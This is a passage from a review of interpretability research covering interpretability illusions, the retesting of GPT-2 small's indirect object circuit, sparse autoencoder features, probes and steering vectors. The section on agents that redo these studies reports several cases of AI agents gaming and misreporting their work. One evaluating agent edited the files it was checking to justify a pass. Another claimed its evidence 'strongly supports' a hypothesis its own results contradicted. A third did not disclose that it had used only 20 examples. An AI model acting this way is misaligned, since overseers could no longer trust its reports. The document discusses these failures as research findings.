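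A computational null exposed the problem, which a held-out test with new names, places and templates did not reveal. When the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones, they could still find a direction, and its effect was even stronger. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in almost any MLP block that lies between two communicating parts of a model.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them helped develop. They agree that the geometry is common but see it as an ordinary fact about how networks represent information, and object to calling it an illusion.

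Wu, Geiger and colleagues mainly argue that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third unit does the copying. They remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, patch the remainder from input 5 into input 1, and get 1.8 instead of 5. This removes 80% of the effect, so the correct direction would count as an illusion under the test.

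This calculation is less damaging than it looks, because it uses the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patched along the remainder's direction, which stretches it back to length 1. The output is then 5, and the third unit passes the test. But the illusory direction also passes, because this network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden activity. Without the stretching, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one 20%. So with or without the stretching, the test can't identify the illusion in the example meant to explain it. The GPT-2 results don't have this flaw, since the MLP block's output has 768 dimensions. They also include the comparison with the whole block.

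Wu, Geiger and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction made GPT-2 small choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. They consider this a failure to find anything, not a convincing but false discovery. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to a signal and that three with this much effect would reliably change the answer. Both sides have a point, since the logits could have misled a reader even though the answers would not have.

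The reply is strongest on another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions that made a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that such a direction may represent nothing more interesting than "give the other prompt's answer", and that it would probably fail on other facts.

The two camps have since moved closer together. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) lists Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as an author of the illusion paper's 2024 conference version. Christopher Potts, who also co-wrote the reply, worked on *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), which treats the problem as one case of a wider one. Grant and colleagues show that common interventions often push a model's activity outside the range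 that real inputs produce. This is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway. Which of these matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

The most recent work, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), attributes much of the problem to how the direction is trained. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if a state is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, approximately, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the MLP block, the remaining activity thus contributes about −55%, which offsets the learned direction's 46.7%. DAS tends to pick parts whose effect exceeds the whole's because it usually rewards a direction for having as large an effect as possible. In 14 models, they instead trained directions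 just before the output to match the effect of the whole state, and most of the excess disappeared.

The remaining dispute is partly about wording. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP block could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and that their conclusion relies on treating attention heads and MLP blocks as meaningful units. Still, the evidence doesn't support saying that GPT-2 small uses this block to pass on the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream, and *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows that advice. Patching the whole component as well takes one more run and would have revealed the problem here.

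### Tasks, templates or single prompts

Even when a mechanism is real, it is unclear how much one explanation should cover. Early circuit studies often traced single prompts. Researchers then began averaging over many prompts to explain a whole task. Wu and colleagues doubt that this can succeed, because a task can be worded in endless ways, and if different wordings activate different circuits, nobody can find them all. They add that nobody could then reliably predict how steering a task's circuit would affect a prompt with a new wording.

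Others respond by having each explanation cover fewer inputs. One proposal is to look for a separate circuit for each prompt template. Rai and colleagues look for one for each group of similar prompts, though they treat their groups only as hypotheses about mechanisms.

| What one circuit should explain | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A whole task | Applies to any wording, if it is right | Several mechanisms may be mixed together |
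| One template | Easy to define and to test | May not apply to the next template |
| A group of similar prompts | Can cut across templates | The groups may reflect noise in the search |
| One prompt | Can account for a particular answer | Little protection against overfitting |

Smaller units make high faithfulness easier to achieve and less informative. The directions trained on one pair of facts are an extreme example. Smaller units also increase the number of apparent mechanisms, and the circuits of Makou and colleagues show that some of the differences between them may not matter to what the model computes.

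Endless templates don't require endless circuits, which also weakens the argument from endless wordings. The subject-verb agreement templates that Wu and colleagues tested in GPT-2 small formed only two groups. Researchers could estimate how much they are missing by drawing new templates at random from a stated population, such as the ways real users phrase a request. If 60 templates in a row fit the known groups, the researchers could be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of the population needs a new group.

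Gur-Arieh and colleagues seem to have the best solution. They explained the whole task using several mechanisms, with a formula for how much each one contributes at each position in the list. Narrow mechanisms can add up to a general explanation if researchers can predict which will operate on a new prompt. Nobody yet has a rule for predicting this across different wordings of subject-verb agreement.

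### What one good case can prove

For some purposes, a narrow finding is enough. Suppose researchers show that a model inserts a security flaw into code whenever the request contains a certain phrase, and they identify the components responsible. Even if the finding applied to only one request in 10,000, it would prove that the mechanism exists and be a good reason not to release the model. Finding no effect on ordinary requests wouldn't count against it.

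Existence claims still need good evidence. The researchers would have to show that the components produce the flaw when the model runs normally, because an intervention can activate a pathway that is otherwise inactive. They would also need to repeat the result on new requests containing the phrase, to make sure that the phrase triggers the flaw and not some other feature of the original requests.

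A single case can't show how common a mechanism is. Merullo and colleagues offer some evidence because they tested 24 kinds of fact, and the model's accuracy far exceeded the success of the edits for only two. However, other researchers had compiled the list of facts, so this proportion may not hold for everything the model knows.

Critics of relying on interpretability for safety argue that the risks arise in the exceptions, so an explanation of typical behaviour may leave out what matters most. Simple arithmetic supports their concern. If a dangerous mechanism operates on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 on every other prompt and 0 on these would still average 0.9999. To rule out such a mechanism, researchers have to search for inputs that would trigger it. Finding none is reassuring only to the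 extent that the same search method has reliably found triggers deliberately hidden by other people.

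## What happened when published circuits were tested on other prompts?

Researchers have retested the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small more often than any other, so it is the best guide to how well published circuits work on other prompts. Most of the retests date from 2023 and 2024, and later work has changed how to interpret some of them.

### How the circuits did on their original prompts

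A circuit that fails on new prompts may also have been wrong for the original ones. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six circuits under their original conditions. Two came from networks whose weights were compiled from short programs, so the correct circuits were known. Two were GPT-2 small's circuits for identifying indirect objects and for comparing years. The last two came from small transformers. One continues a repeated pattern, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley" (the induction task), and the other predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function (the docstring task).

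Shi and colleagues set three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts, within 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is disabled, the performance of the rest should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** each edge in the circuit should matter more than most edges from paths added at random.

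| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstrings | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures on equivalence are less serious than they sound. The indirect object circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference on average, so the full model will have a larger logit difference on most prompts, and the circuit would probably still fail if it kept 97%. The minimality results are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

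In an easier test, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model, probably because even a random circuit that large usually lacks some edge that the task needs. The published circuits therefore reflected something real about their original prompts, but they included unnecessary parts and left out some that mattered.

### When both names occur twice

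Put simply, the indirect object circuit discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Nainani and colleagues wrote prompts on which this procedure can't work. In one version, they added a second mention of Mary to the usual prompt, so that both names occurred twice: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was happy ...". Another version included a further sentence that mentioned Mary a third time. They ran the full model and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind.

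| Mentions of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The first row replicates the original result. In the other two, GPT-2 small still scores "Mary" higher, but by a smaller margin, while the circuit's margin is almost as large as before. The gap between the circuit and the model it is supposed to explain grew from 0.37 to 1.95. Someone who measured only how often the circuit gave the right answer would have missed this and reported nearly perfect transfer.

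Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers score it, an effect they call S2 hacking (S2 is the second mention of the subject, John). The original prompts repeat only John's name, so the circuit's duplicate token heads receive input only from his second mention. To score the circuit, researchers replace activity on all other paths with averages, which on the new prompts erases the information that "Mary" is repeated too. Only John's repetition reaches the S-inhibition heads, which then steer the name movers away from "John".

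The attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, one S-inhibition head (head 6 in layer 8) attended about equally to the second mentions of both names. In the isolated circuit, it attended more than twice as much to John's.

The researchers then searched for the model's circuit on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 edges added to the original 110 for Mary's second mention and another 10 for her third. The enlarged circuits recovered 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. The perfect overlap in heads is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers built the new circuits by adding to the old one. But they measured the effect of every other head and found none important enough to add.

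GPT-2 small seems to choose between two repeated names partly by their order. Both the model and the enlarged circuit did better when Mary came first, and an early head attended mostly to whichever name came first. This fits the later finding that GPT-2 small's circuits for this task fall into two groups by name order.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is a fair description of the heads, but the published set of edges was incomplete for the new prompts, and the three-step procedure doesn't explain how the model answers them.

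### Searching for the worst prompts

A circuit that does well on average over 200 prompts can still do badly on some of them. For each of three published circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones and ran every combination, replacing activity outside the circuit with activity from the corrupted prompt. They compared the circuit's probabilities for every possible next token with the full model's, using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 would mean a probability of about 0.6%.

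They also repeated the test with matched prompts. For indirect objects, the corrupted prompt had the same place and gift as the ordinary one and differed only in the names.

| Task | Average, any corrupted prompt | Worst | Average, matched | Worst, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstrings | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Comparing years | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

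Matching the prompts made a large difference, so much of the mismatch in the first two columns comes from the harsher replacement. The researchers argue that the harsher version is fair because the mechanism described for the circuit doesn't depend on the place or the gift, so changing them shouldn't matter. That is a reasonable test of the description, but its discoverers never claimed that the circuit would survive such replacements.

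In eight of the ten worst cases in the harsher test, the circuit's most likely next word was "them". The researchers suggest that the circuit did poorly on prompts about kisses and necklaces because other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts. They didn't test this idea, and it can't be the whole explanation, since four of the ten worst cases involved a basketball.

The matched test produced fewer bad failures, but they were harder to excuse. In each of the ten worst cases listed, the model gave the right name and the circuit gave the wrong one, usually with high confidence. All ten prompts used the same wording, in which two people "had a lot of fun" somewhere. Failures this bad were rare, since 99% of matched pairs had a divergence below 2.5.

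Looking for rare failures does not necessarily take many prompts. The researchers calculated that 1,049 independent random samples are enough to put an upper limit on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the kinds of prompt in the sample, and their prompts included only eight different gifts.

### Why both studies can be right

Nainani and colleagues found a circuit that generalises surprisingly well, while uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found one that fails on harmless prompts from its own task. These results are compatible because the first study mainly measured which heads matter on average, while the second tested whether the circuit alone reproduces the model's output on every prompt. A model can use the same heads on every prompt and still rely on parts of the model outside the circuit for some of them.

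Logit difference and KL divergence can also give opposite results for the same prompt. In one of the worst cases, Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The circuit gave "them" a logit of 16.6, "the" 16.3 and "Tiffany" 14.8, with "Sean" somewhere lower. This is a success by the logit difference between the two names, because "Tiffany" scored higher than "Sean", but the third-worst failure in a million by KL divergence.

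The logit difference is the fairer measure if the circuit is supposed to explain only the choice between the names. But the circuit still fails by that measure in the worst matched cases, where it chose the wrong name. It is reasonable to believe that these 26 heads are mostly responsible for choosing a name, but the isolated circuit isn't a reliable way to check the model's answer to a particular prompt.

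### When a terrible score means little

Some bad scores on single prompts are much less worrying. Miller and colleagues had found in 2024 that circuits with good average scores could be far off on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues replied in 2026 that the most extreme scores often come from the way researchers define the measure:

unfaithfulness = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|

Q is how far the output moves towards the right answer when the input changes from the corrupted prompt to the original one. A perfect circuit scores 0. If the model's own effect is close to zero, however, the formula divides by a tiny number. Here are two invented prompts:

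| | Q_model | Q_circuit | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Prompt B | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.04 | 20 |

The circuit is closer to the model on prompt B, but its score there is 80 times worse.

Wu and colleagues saw this on real prompts. For one subject-verb agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, while a larger circuit for the same prompt scored about 80. Across three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the worst scores tended to come from prompts on which the model's effect was almost zero, even though the actual gap between circuit and model tended to be larger on prompts with a strong effect. The pattern appeared even when the researchers found a separate circuit for each prompt, so applying an average circuit to unusual prompts can't fully explain it.

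Wu and colleagues also explain why it is harder for a circuit to score well when the model's effect is weak. When the effect is stronger on one prompt than another, most of the increase comes from the edges that were already important, while the minor edges contribute about the same amount on both. The minor edges that the circuit leaves out therefore make up a larger share of the total when the effect is weak. The paper calls this selective contribution scaling.

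This is a good reply to alarming percentages for single prompts, but it doesn't explain the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found. They used KL divergence, which doesn't divide by the model's effect, and the model strongly preferred the right name in those cases. The reply also doesn't explain the prompts with three mentions of Mary, where the gap itself grew. Reporting the gap next to the ratio makes these situations easy to tell apart.

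### The same heads on a different task

A circuit would be more useful if it also explained other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) first reports that GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family, has all the main kinds of head from the indirect object circuit. It then studies a task that looks quite different, in which the prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil.

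Of the 32 heads that appeared in either circuit, 25 (78%) appeared in both. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word (the name in one, the object in the other) and later heads copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly in the middle, where S-inhibition heads mark the word to avoid in the indirect-object task, while a different set of heads indicates which object the question is about in the colour task.

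GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, though it always chose one of the three listed colours. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the S-inhibition heads were active but not receiving a useful signal. They forced three of these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head that directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

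The increase in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The effect on heads they hadn't changed is better evidence. The copying heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the indirect object circuit. This part of the circuit seems to be a general mechanism for choosing among words in the prompt. The model doesn't use it for every task, since the year-comparison circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the indirect object circuit.

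### Other models and stages of training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked how Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters performed the indirect object task during training. Once the circuit had formed, each model kept using the same main steps for the rest of its 300 billion training tokens, but the roles of individual heads changed. In the smallest model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, while other heads took over that role.

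Tigges and colleagues checked each step by disabling the heads responsible for it and comparing the damage with that from disabling every head that could have contributed. The heads that act directly on the answer accounted for more than 70% of the effect, and the heads responsible for earlier steps generally accounted for more than half. The rest may come through other routes, which a search for known kinds of head could miss. The study used only 70 prompts from the original generator, so it shows that the steps hold in new models but doesn't test whether they hold with new wording.

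Some heads in the original GPT-2 small circuit make the right name less likely, but Tigges and colleagues found that similar heads in Pythia help by lowering the score of the repeated name. Merullo and colleagues had found the same in GPT-2 medium, where a head of this kind had the largest direct effect on the logit difference. The smallest Pythia model that could do the task had no duplicate token heads and used other heads to detect the repetition.

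A newer method compares models without identifying individual attention heads. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, made ten variants of each model by altering components outside its indirect object circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. They checked whether a model's internal activity resembled its own variants' activity more than another model's. A score near 1 means the two models are indistinguishable by this comparison. Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two families.

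Sun and Toneva conclude that researchers could study a small Pythia model instead of a large one for this task. Their method separated six hand-written algorithms in a test on toy models. But models in one family also share a design and training data, which could make their activity similar even if their algorithms differ. The low score between families needn't contradict the similarities that Tigges and colleagues found, because two models can follow the same broad steps but differ in the details.

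### What has changed since 2024

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studied the indirect object task on a wider range of sentences than earlier work. It used 165 natural sentence patterns to identify a small set of directions, called a core, in each of six models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. It then tested the cores on 27 unseen patterns with new names and on the original 15 templates. Cores taken only from the last word of the prompt fell below the study's pass mark on both sets.

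Newer studies also test for problems that average scores can hide. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. The model gets only 640 of the 60,000 prompts wrong, so a circuit that always gave the right name would agree with it about 99% of the time without explaining any of its errors. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tests all 16,384 combinations of 14 important heads in GPT-2 small and in five models trained the same way from different random seeds. Because it tests every combination, its result for those 14 heads can't depend on which circuit a search happens to find first.

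Rai and colleagues found failed transfers for this task, which also makes Nainani and colleagues' optimistic conclusion harder to generalise. But Rai and colleagues isolated circuits made of edges, so the heads could have stayed the same even when a transfer failed.

### When AI agents repeat the analysis

AI agents have begun to redo these studies, which could make retests take much less work. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) gave agents the goals and hypotheses of ten known analyses and had them plan and run the experiments. Another agent, MechEvalAgent, then reran the code and compared the results with the written conclusions.

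In the indirect object replication, the agent reported the expected conclusion, that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, even though its circuit had scored −4.2% of the model's performance. The negative score means that the circuit slightly favored the wrong name. The agent's circuit or code was probably wrong. Nainani and colleagues had reproduced the original circuit with a score of 0.90, so the agent's result is not evidence against it.

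Another replication examined how a model predicts acronyms. The agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's logits and the model's, but didn't disclose that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72, so in this case the shortcut made the result look worse.

Bai and colleagues also evaluated ten open-ended projects by agents and ten code repositories from human researchers. Across all 30, about 23% had insufficiently justified conclusions. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility problem, but this figure includes missing software packages and errors that an agent corrected a few steps later. The evaluating agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human judges identified, plus 51 others. In early runs, however, it sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass. The agents date from the beginning of 2026, so current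 ones may do better.

Memorization is a more lasting problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 described the indirect object circuit and its types of heads from memory, although it attributed the work to Anthropic and gave the wrong title. An agent that has memorized the published answer can reproduce it without using the experiment's results. New prompts help only if the agent has to predict something the original paper doesn't report, such as the ten extra edges in the circuit when a prompt mentions Mary a second time.

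### The retests side by side

| Finding | What researchers varied | What held | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object and year circuits (Shi and colleagues) | Stricter tests, original prompts | Far more faithful than random circuits | All three strict tests |
| Indirect object circuit (Nainani and colleagues) | Number of times "Mary" occurs | All 26 heads | The published edges and the three-step description |
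| Indirect object circuit (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso) | Single prompts and the source of replacement activity | A much closer match on average with matched prompts | The right name in the worst cases |
| Year circuit (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso) | The same | A valid year as the most likely answer, even in the worst cases | Close agreement on probabilities with unmatched prompts |
| Indirect object circuit (Merullo and colleagues) | A larger model and a colour task | The main steps, and 25 of 32 heads across the two tasks | Useful S-inhibition on the colour task |
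| Indirect object circuit (Tigges and colleagues) | Model size and stage of training | The main steps | The jobs of individual heads |
| Indirect object mechanism (Sun and Toneva) | Model family | Similar activity within each family | Similar activity between families |
| Agents' replications (Bai and colleagues) | Who ran the analysis | A similar acronym circuit when rerun | The agent's conclusion about indirect objects |

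## Do features, steering vectors and probes work beyond the inputs they were found on?

The indirect object circuit is an account of how a model carries out one task, but many other findings concern a concept, such as deception. Researchers find a feature or direction in a model's activity that seems to represent deception, then use it to detect deception, make the model more or less deceptive, or explain what the model is doing. Each use needs its own evidence, as Joshi and colleagues argued using the example of refusals.

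### Features that respond to more than text

The best-known evidence that features generalise comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which describes three sparse autoencoders trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, but roughly 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

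One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. This feature and several others were also active on relevant images, even though the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text. Many features were active on the same concept in different languages. Some were active on both concrete and abstract cases, such as code with a security flaw and a general discussion of security flaws.

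Images are a harder test than more text because a photograph has no wording in common with the text used to train the autoencoder. Even within text, the BERT neuron that seemed to detect song titles stopped fitting its label when the sentences came from another source.

Templeton and colleagues checked a feature's label by having another Claude model rate how well it fitted text on which the feature was active. They also checked whether changing the feature changed the model's output to match the label. Because the ratings cover only text on which the feature was active, they can't show how often the feature misses the concept. A bridge feature that was inactive on every French sentence about bridges could still get a perfect rating.

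Templeton and colleagues chose their first example features because they had clear interpretations, and say that these don't represent all features. They also say that they lack rigorous ways to test whether features faithfully capture the model's computation. They warn that a model with features related to deception may not be able to lie, and may not lie even if it can.

### The coffee feature and the coffin

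In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce these results. They couldn't access Claude's internals, so they used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, with public autoencoders that have 32,768 features for each of its 32 layers.

Their main example was a feature that another language model had labelled as mentions of coffee. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more active the more closely a sentence related to coffee. When the researchers increased its activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Features for sadness, for lists and for phrases like "would have" also behaved as their labels suggested.

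Other labels fitted badly once the researchers tried new text:

| Label, in short | When the feature was active |
|---|---|
| Coffee (a different feature, in layer 29) | On "coff", including in "coffin" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | On "exposure" in photography too |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | After "cup of" or "drank", even with poison, but not on "coffee" alone |
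| Climate change | On about 97% of all tokens |

When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the layer 29 feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote "casket". So the feature had a consistent effect, but on a string of letters rather than on mentions of a drink. Its label was wrong, which is a different problem from a feature that has no coherent effect.

Labels were also a poor guide to choosing between similar features. Five features in layer 18 had coffee-related labels, and the researchers wrote a list of ten words or phrases to fit each label. On only two of the five lists was the most active of these features the one with the matching label, compared with an average of one for random matching.

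The effects of steering depended on its strength. At a coefficient of 1, a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only at 2 did the model choose tennis. A feature for the health effects of coffee made the model mention coffee at 5 and tea at 6, and by 8 the grammar had started to get worse. These examples are weaker evidence than the coffin example, because Ronge and colleagues fixed the random seed and so had only one sample of text at each setting. A small change to any feature could have switched the answer from baseball to soccer. Taking repeated samples and steering with random directions of the same size would have tested this.

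Ronge and colleagues describe their examples as illustrations and don't estimate how many features fail. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern in a method meant for safety-critical use. This argument is reasonable for anyone who plans to rely on labels, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's findings about particular features, which came from a different model and from autoencoders up to a thousand times larger.

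Better labels would solve part of the problem. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept only features that also seemed to influence the output. They then steered Gemma 2 on AxBench, a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple alternatives in earlier research. The newly labelled features did nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but not as well as asking for the concept in the prompt. Because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches, their result shows that some features steer well, but not that researchers can find one for any concept they choose.

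### Features against simple probes

If features correspond to the concepts a model uses, they should be a good basis for detecting those concepts in unfamiliar text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activity. They compared probes trained on autoencoder features with probes trained on the raw activity of Gemma-2-9B, on 113 yes-or-no tasks.

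They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random "yes" example than to a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For most comparisons, they chose the probe that did best on validation data, first from the ordinary kinds alone and then with feature probes included, and compared the test scores of the two choices. Choosing on validation data avoids the inflated results that come from trying many autoencoders and reporting the one with the best test score. With plenty of training data, they chose a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including feature probes slightly lowered the average test score. Feature probes gave no consistent advantage with scarce or unbalanced data either.

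For eight tasks, the researchers trained the probes on ordinary inputs and tested them on altered ones. They translated some sentences, changed the spelling of names, and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The feature probes often lost more accuracy than logistic regression, one of the simplest standard probes.

In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single feature labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active in English and inactive in French. So although the coffee feature worked in German and Japanese, other features with equally clear labels may not work across languages.

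Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features in the probes might explain the failures. They ranked eight features by relevance and dropped the less relevant ones. On two of the three tasks, using one feature instead of eight raised the AUC on altered inputs by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the alteration had lowered it. The relevant features themselves seemed to be responsible for most of the failure.

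A feature can still be useful for finding out what a probe has learned. On a task of telling human text from ChatGPT's, one feature had an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. A probe trained on that dataset could fail on texts that end differently. The researchers could have found the same flaw by looking at what an ordinary probe responded to. They present their study as one piece of evidence about sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the whole approach.

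Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric reason for such failures in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. A model's activity on one kind of text varies mostly along a limited set of directions, and an autoencoder trained on that text learns to reconstruct activity from them. On another kind of text, such as a different language, the main directions rotate. Lim and colleagues measure the mismatch as a distance between the two sets of directions, and prove that

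extra loss ≥ (γ / 2) × mismatch²

The extra loss is how much more of the new activity is lost than with the best set of directions of the same size. γ measures how clearly the main directions stand out from the rest. Their correction rotates the autoencoder's output directions to fit the new text, and in their experiments it explained the model's behaviour at least as faithfully as retraining the autoencoder did. But by design it doesn't change which features are active on which inputs, so a living-room feature that doesn't activate on French text still wouldn't after the correction.

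### When the average effect hides a reversed one

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activity to make some behaviour more likely. To build one, they take questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and record the model's activity a at the answer. The vector is the average difference:

v = average of [a(question, wanted answer) − a(question, unwanted answer)]

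They then add λv, where λ sets the strength, to the activity on new questions. Steering works on a question if it raises the logit of the wanted answer relative to that of the unwanted one.

Researchers had mostly reported a steering vector's average effect until Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each question separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 datasets, most of them about a model's attitudes or personality. The effect varied widely within every dataset. In several, the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer on almost half the questions.

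An invented example shows how a healthy average can conceal this:

| Effect of the vector | Questions | Change in logit difference on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right way | 70 | +1.5 | +105 |
| Wrong way | 30 | −1.0 | −30 |
| All | 100 | +0.75 on average | +75 |

The standard error of the average is about 0.11, so z is about 6.5 and the p-value is very small, yet the effect is in the wrong direction for 30% of the questions. The tranexamic acid trial had the same pattern. The drug helped patients treated early but seemed to harm those treated late.

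The informal post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* shows that a finding can hold for only some inputs, using a steering dataset about gun rights and an autoencoder feature for identifying indirect objects. The feature seemed important across all the prompts, but it was involved only when the repeated name came first. GPT-2 small's circuits for this task also differ depending on whether the repeated name comes first.

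The post recommends reporting the variance along with the average. In the invented example, this would show that there is a problem, but finding which questions cause it would require separate results for each kind of question. In the comments, the author warns that testing many possible explanations for the variance, or removing prompts until it shrinks, would be p-hacking.

### Why some questions go the wrong way

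Tan and colleagues found that the format of the questions caused some of this variation. They had randomised whether A or B marked the wanted answer in the training data, so that the vector wouldn't just mean "choose A". Even so, some vectors worked much better when the wanted answer was A, and others when it was B. Many also worked better for "Yes" than for "No". These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others.

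In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues looked for a cause of unreliable steering in the vectors themselves. They used 36 similar datasets and seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven shifted the model toward the wanted answers on average, but about a third of the individual effects went the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. This share counts every shift away from the wanted answer, however small, so it doesn't mean that a third of the model's answers got worse.

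The differences that are averaged to make a steering vector can point in different directions. Suppose three training questions give differences of (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0). Their average is (1, 0). The first two point in nearly the same direction as the average, with a cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. The third has a cosine similarity of −1. Adding the average should encourage the behaviour on questions like the first two and discourage it on questions like the third.

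Braun and colleagues found that vectors worked better and more reliably when the activation differences in the training data pointed in similar directions. Researchers can measure this agreement with little computation before steering, which helps them spot vectors that may be unreliable. In a thesis that covers the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that a single direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model may represent what people treat as one behaviour as several separate ones. If so, dividing the dataset could produce several vectors that work better than the original.

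It is harder to claim that a successful steering vector is the model's own representation of the behaviour. Braun and colleagues used different prompt types to make vectors for the same behaviour. The prompt types performed about equally well overall, but the vectors they produced had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, which means their directions were almost unrelated.

### Steering on new prompts, models and tasks

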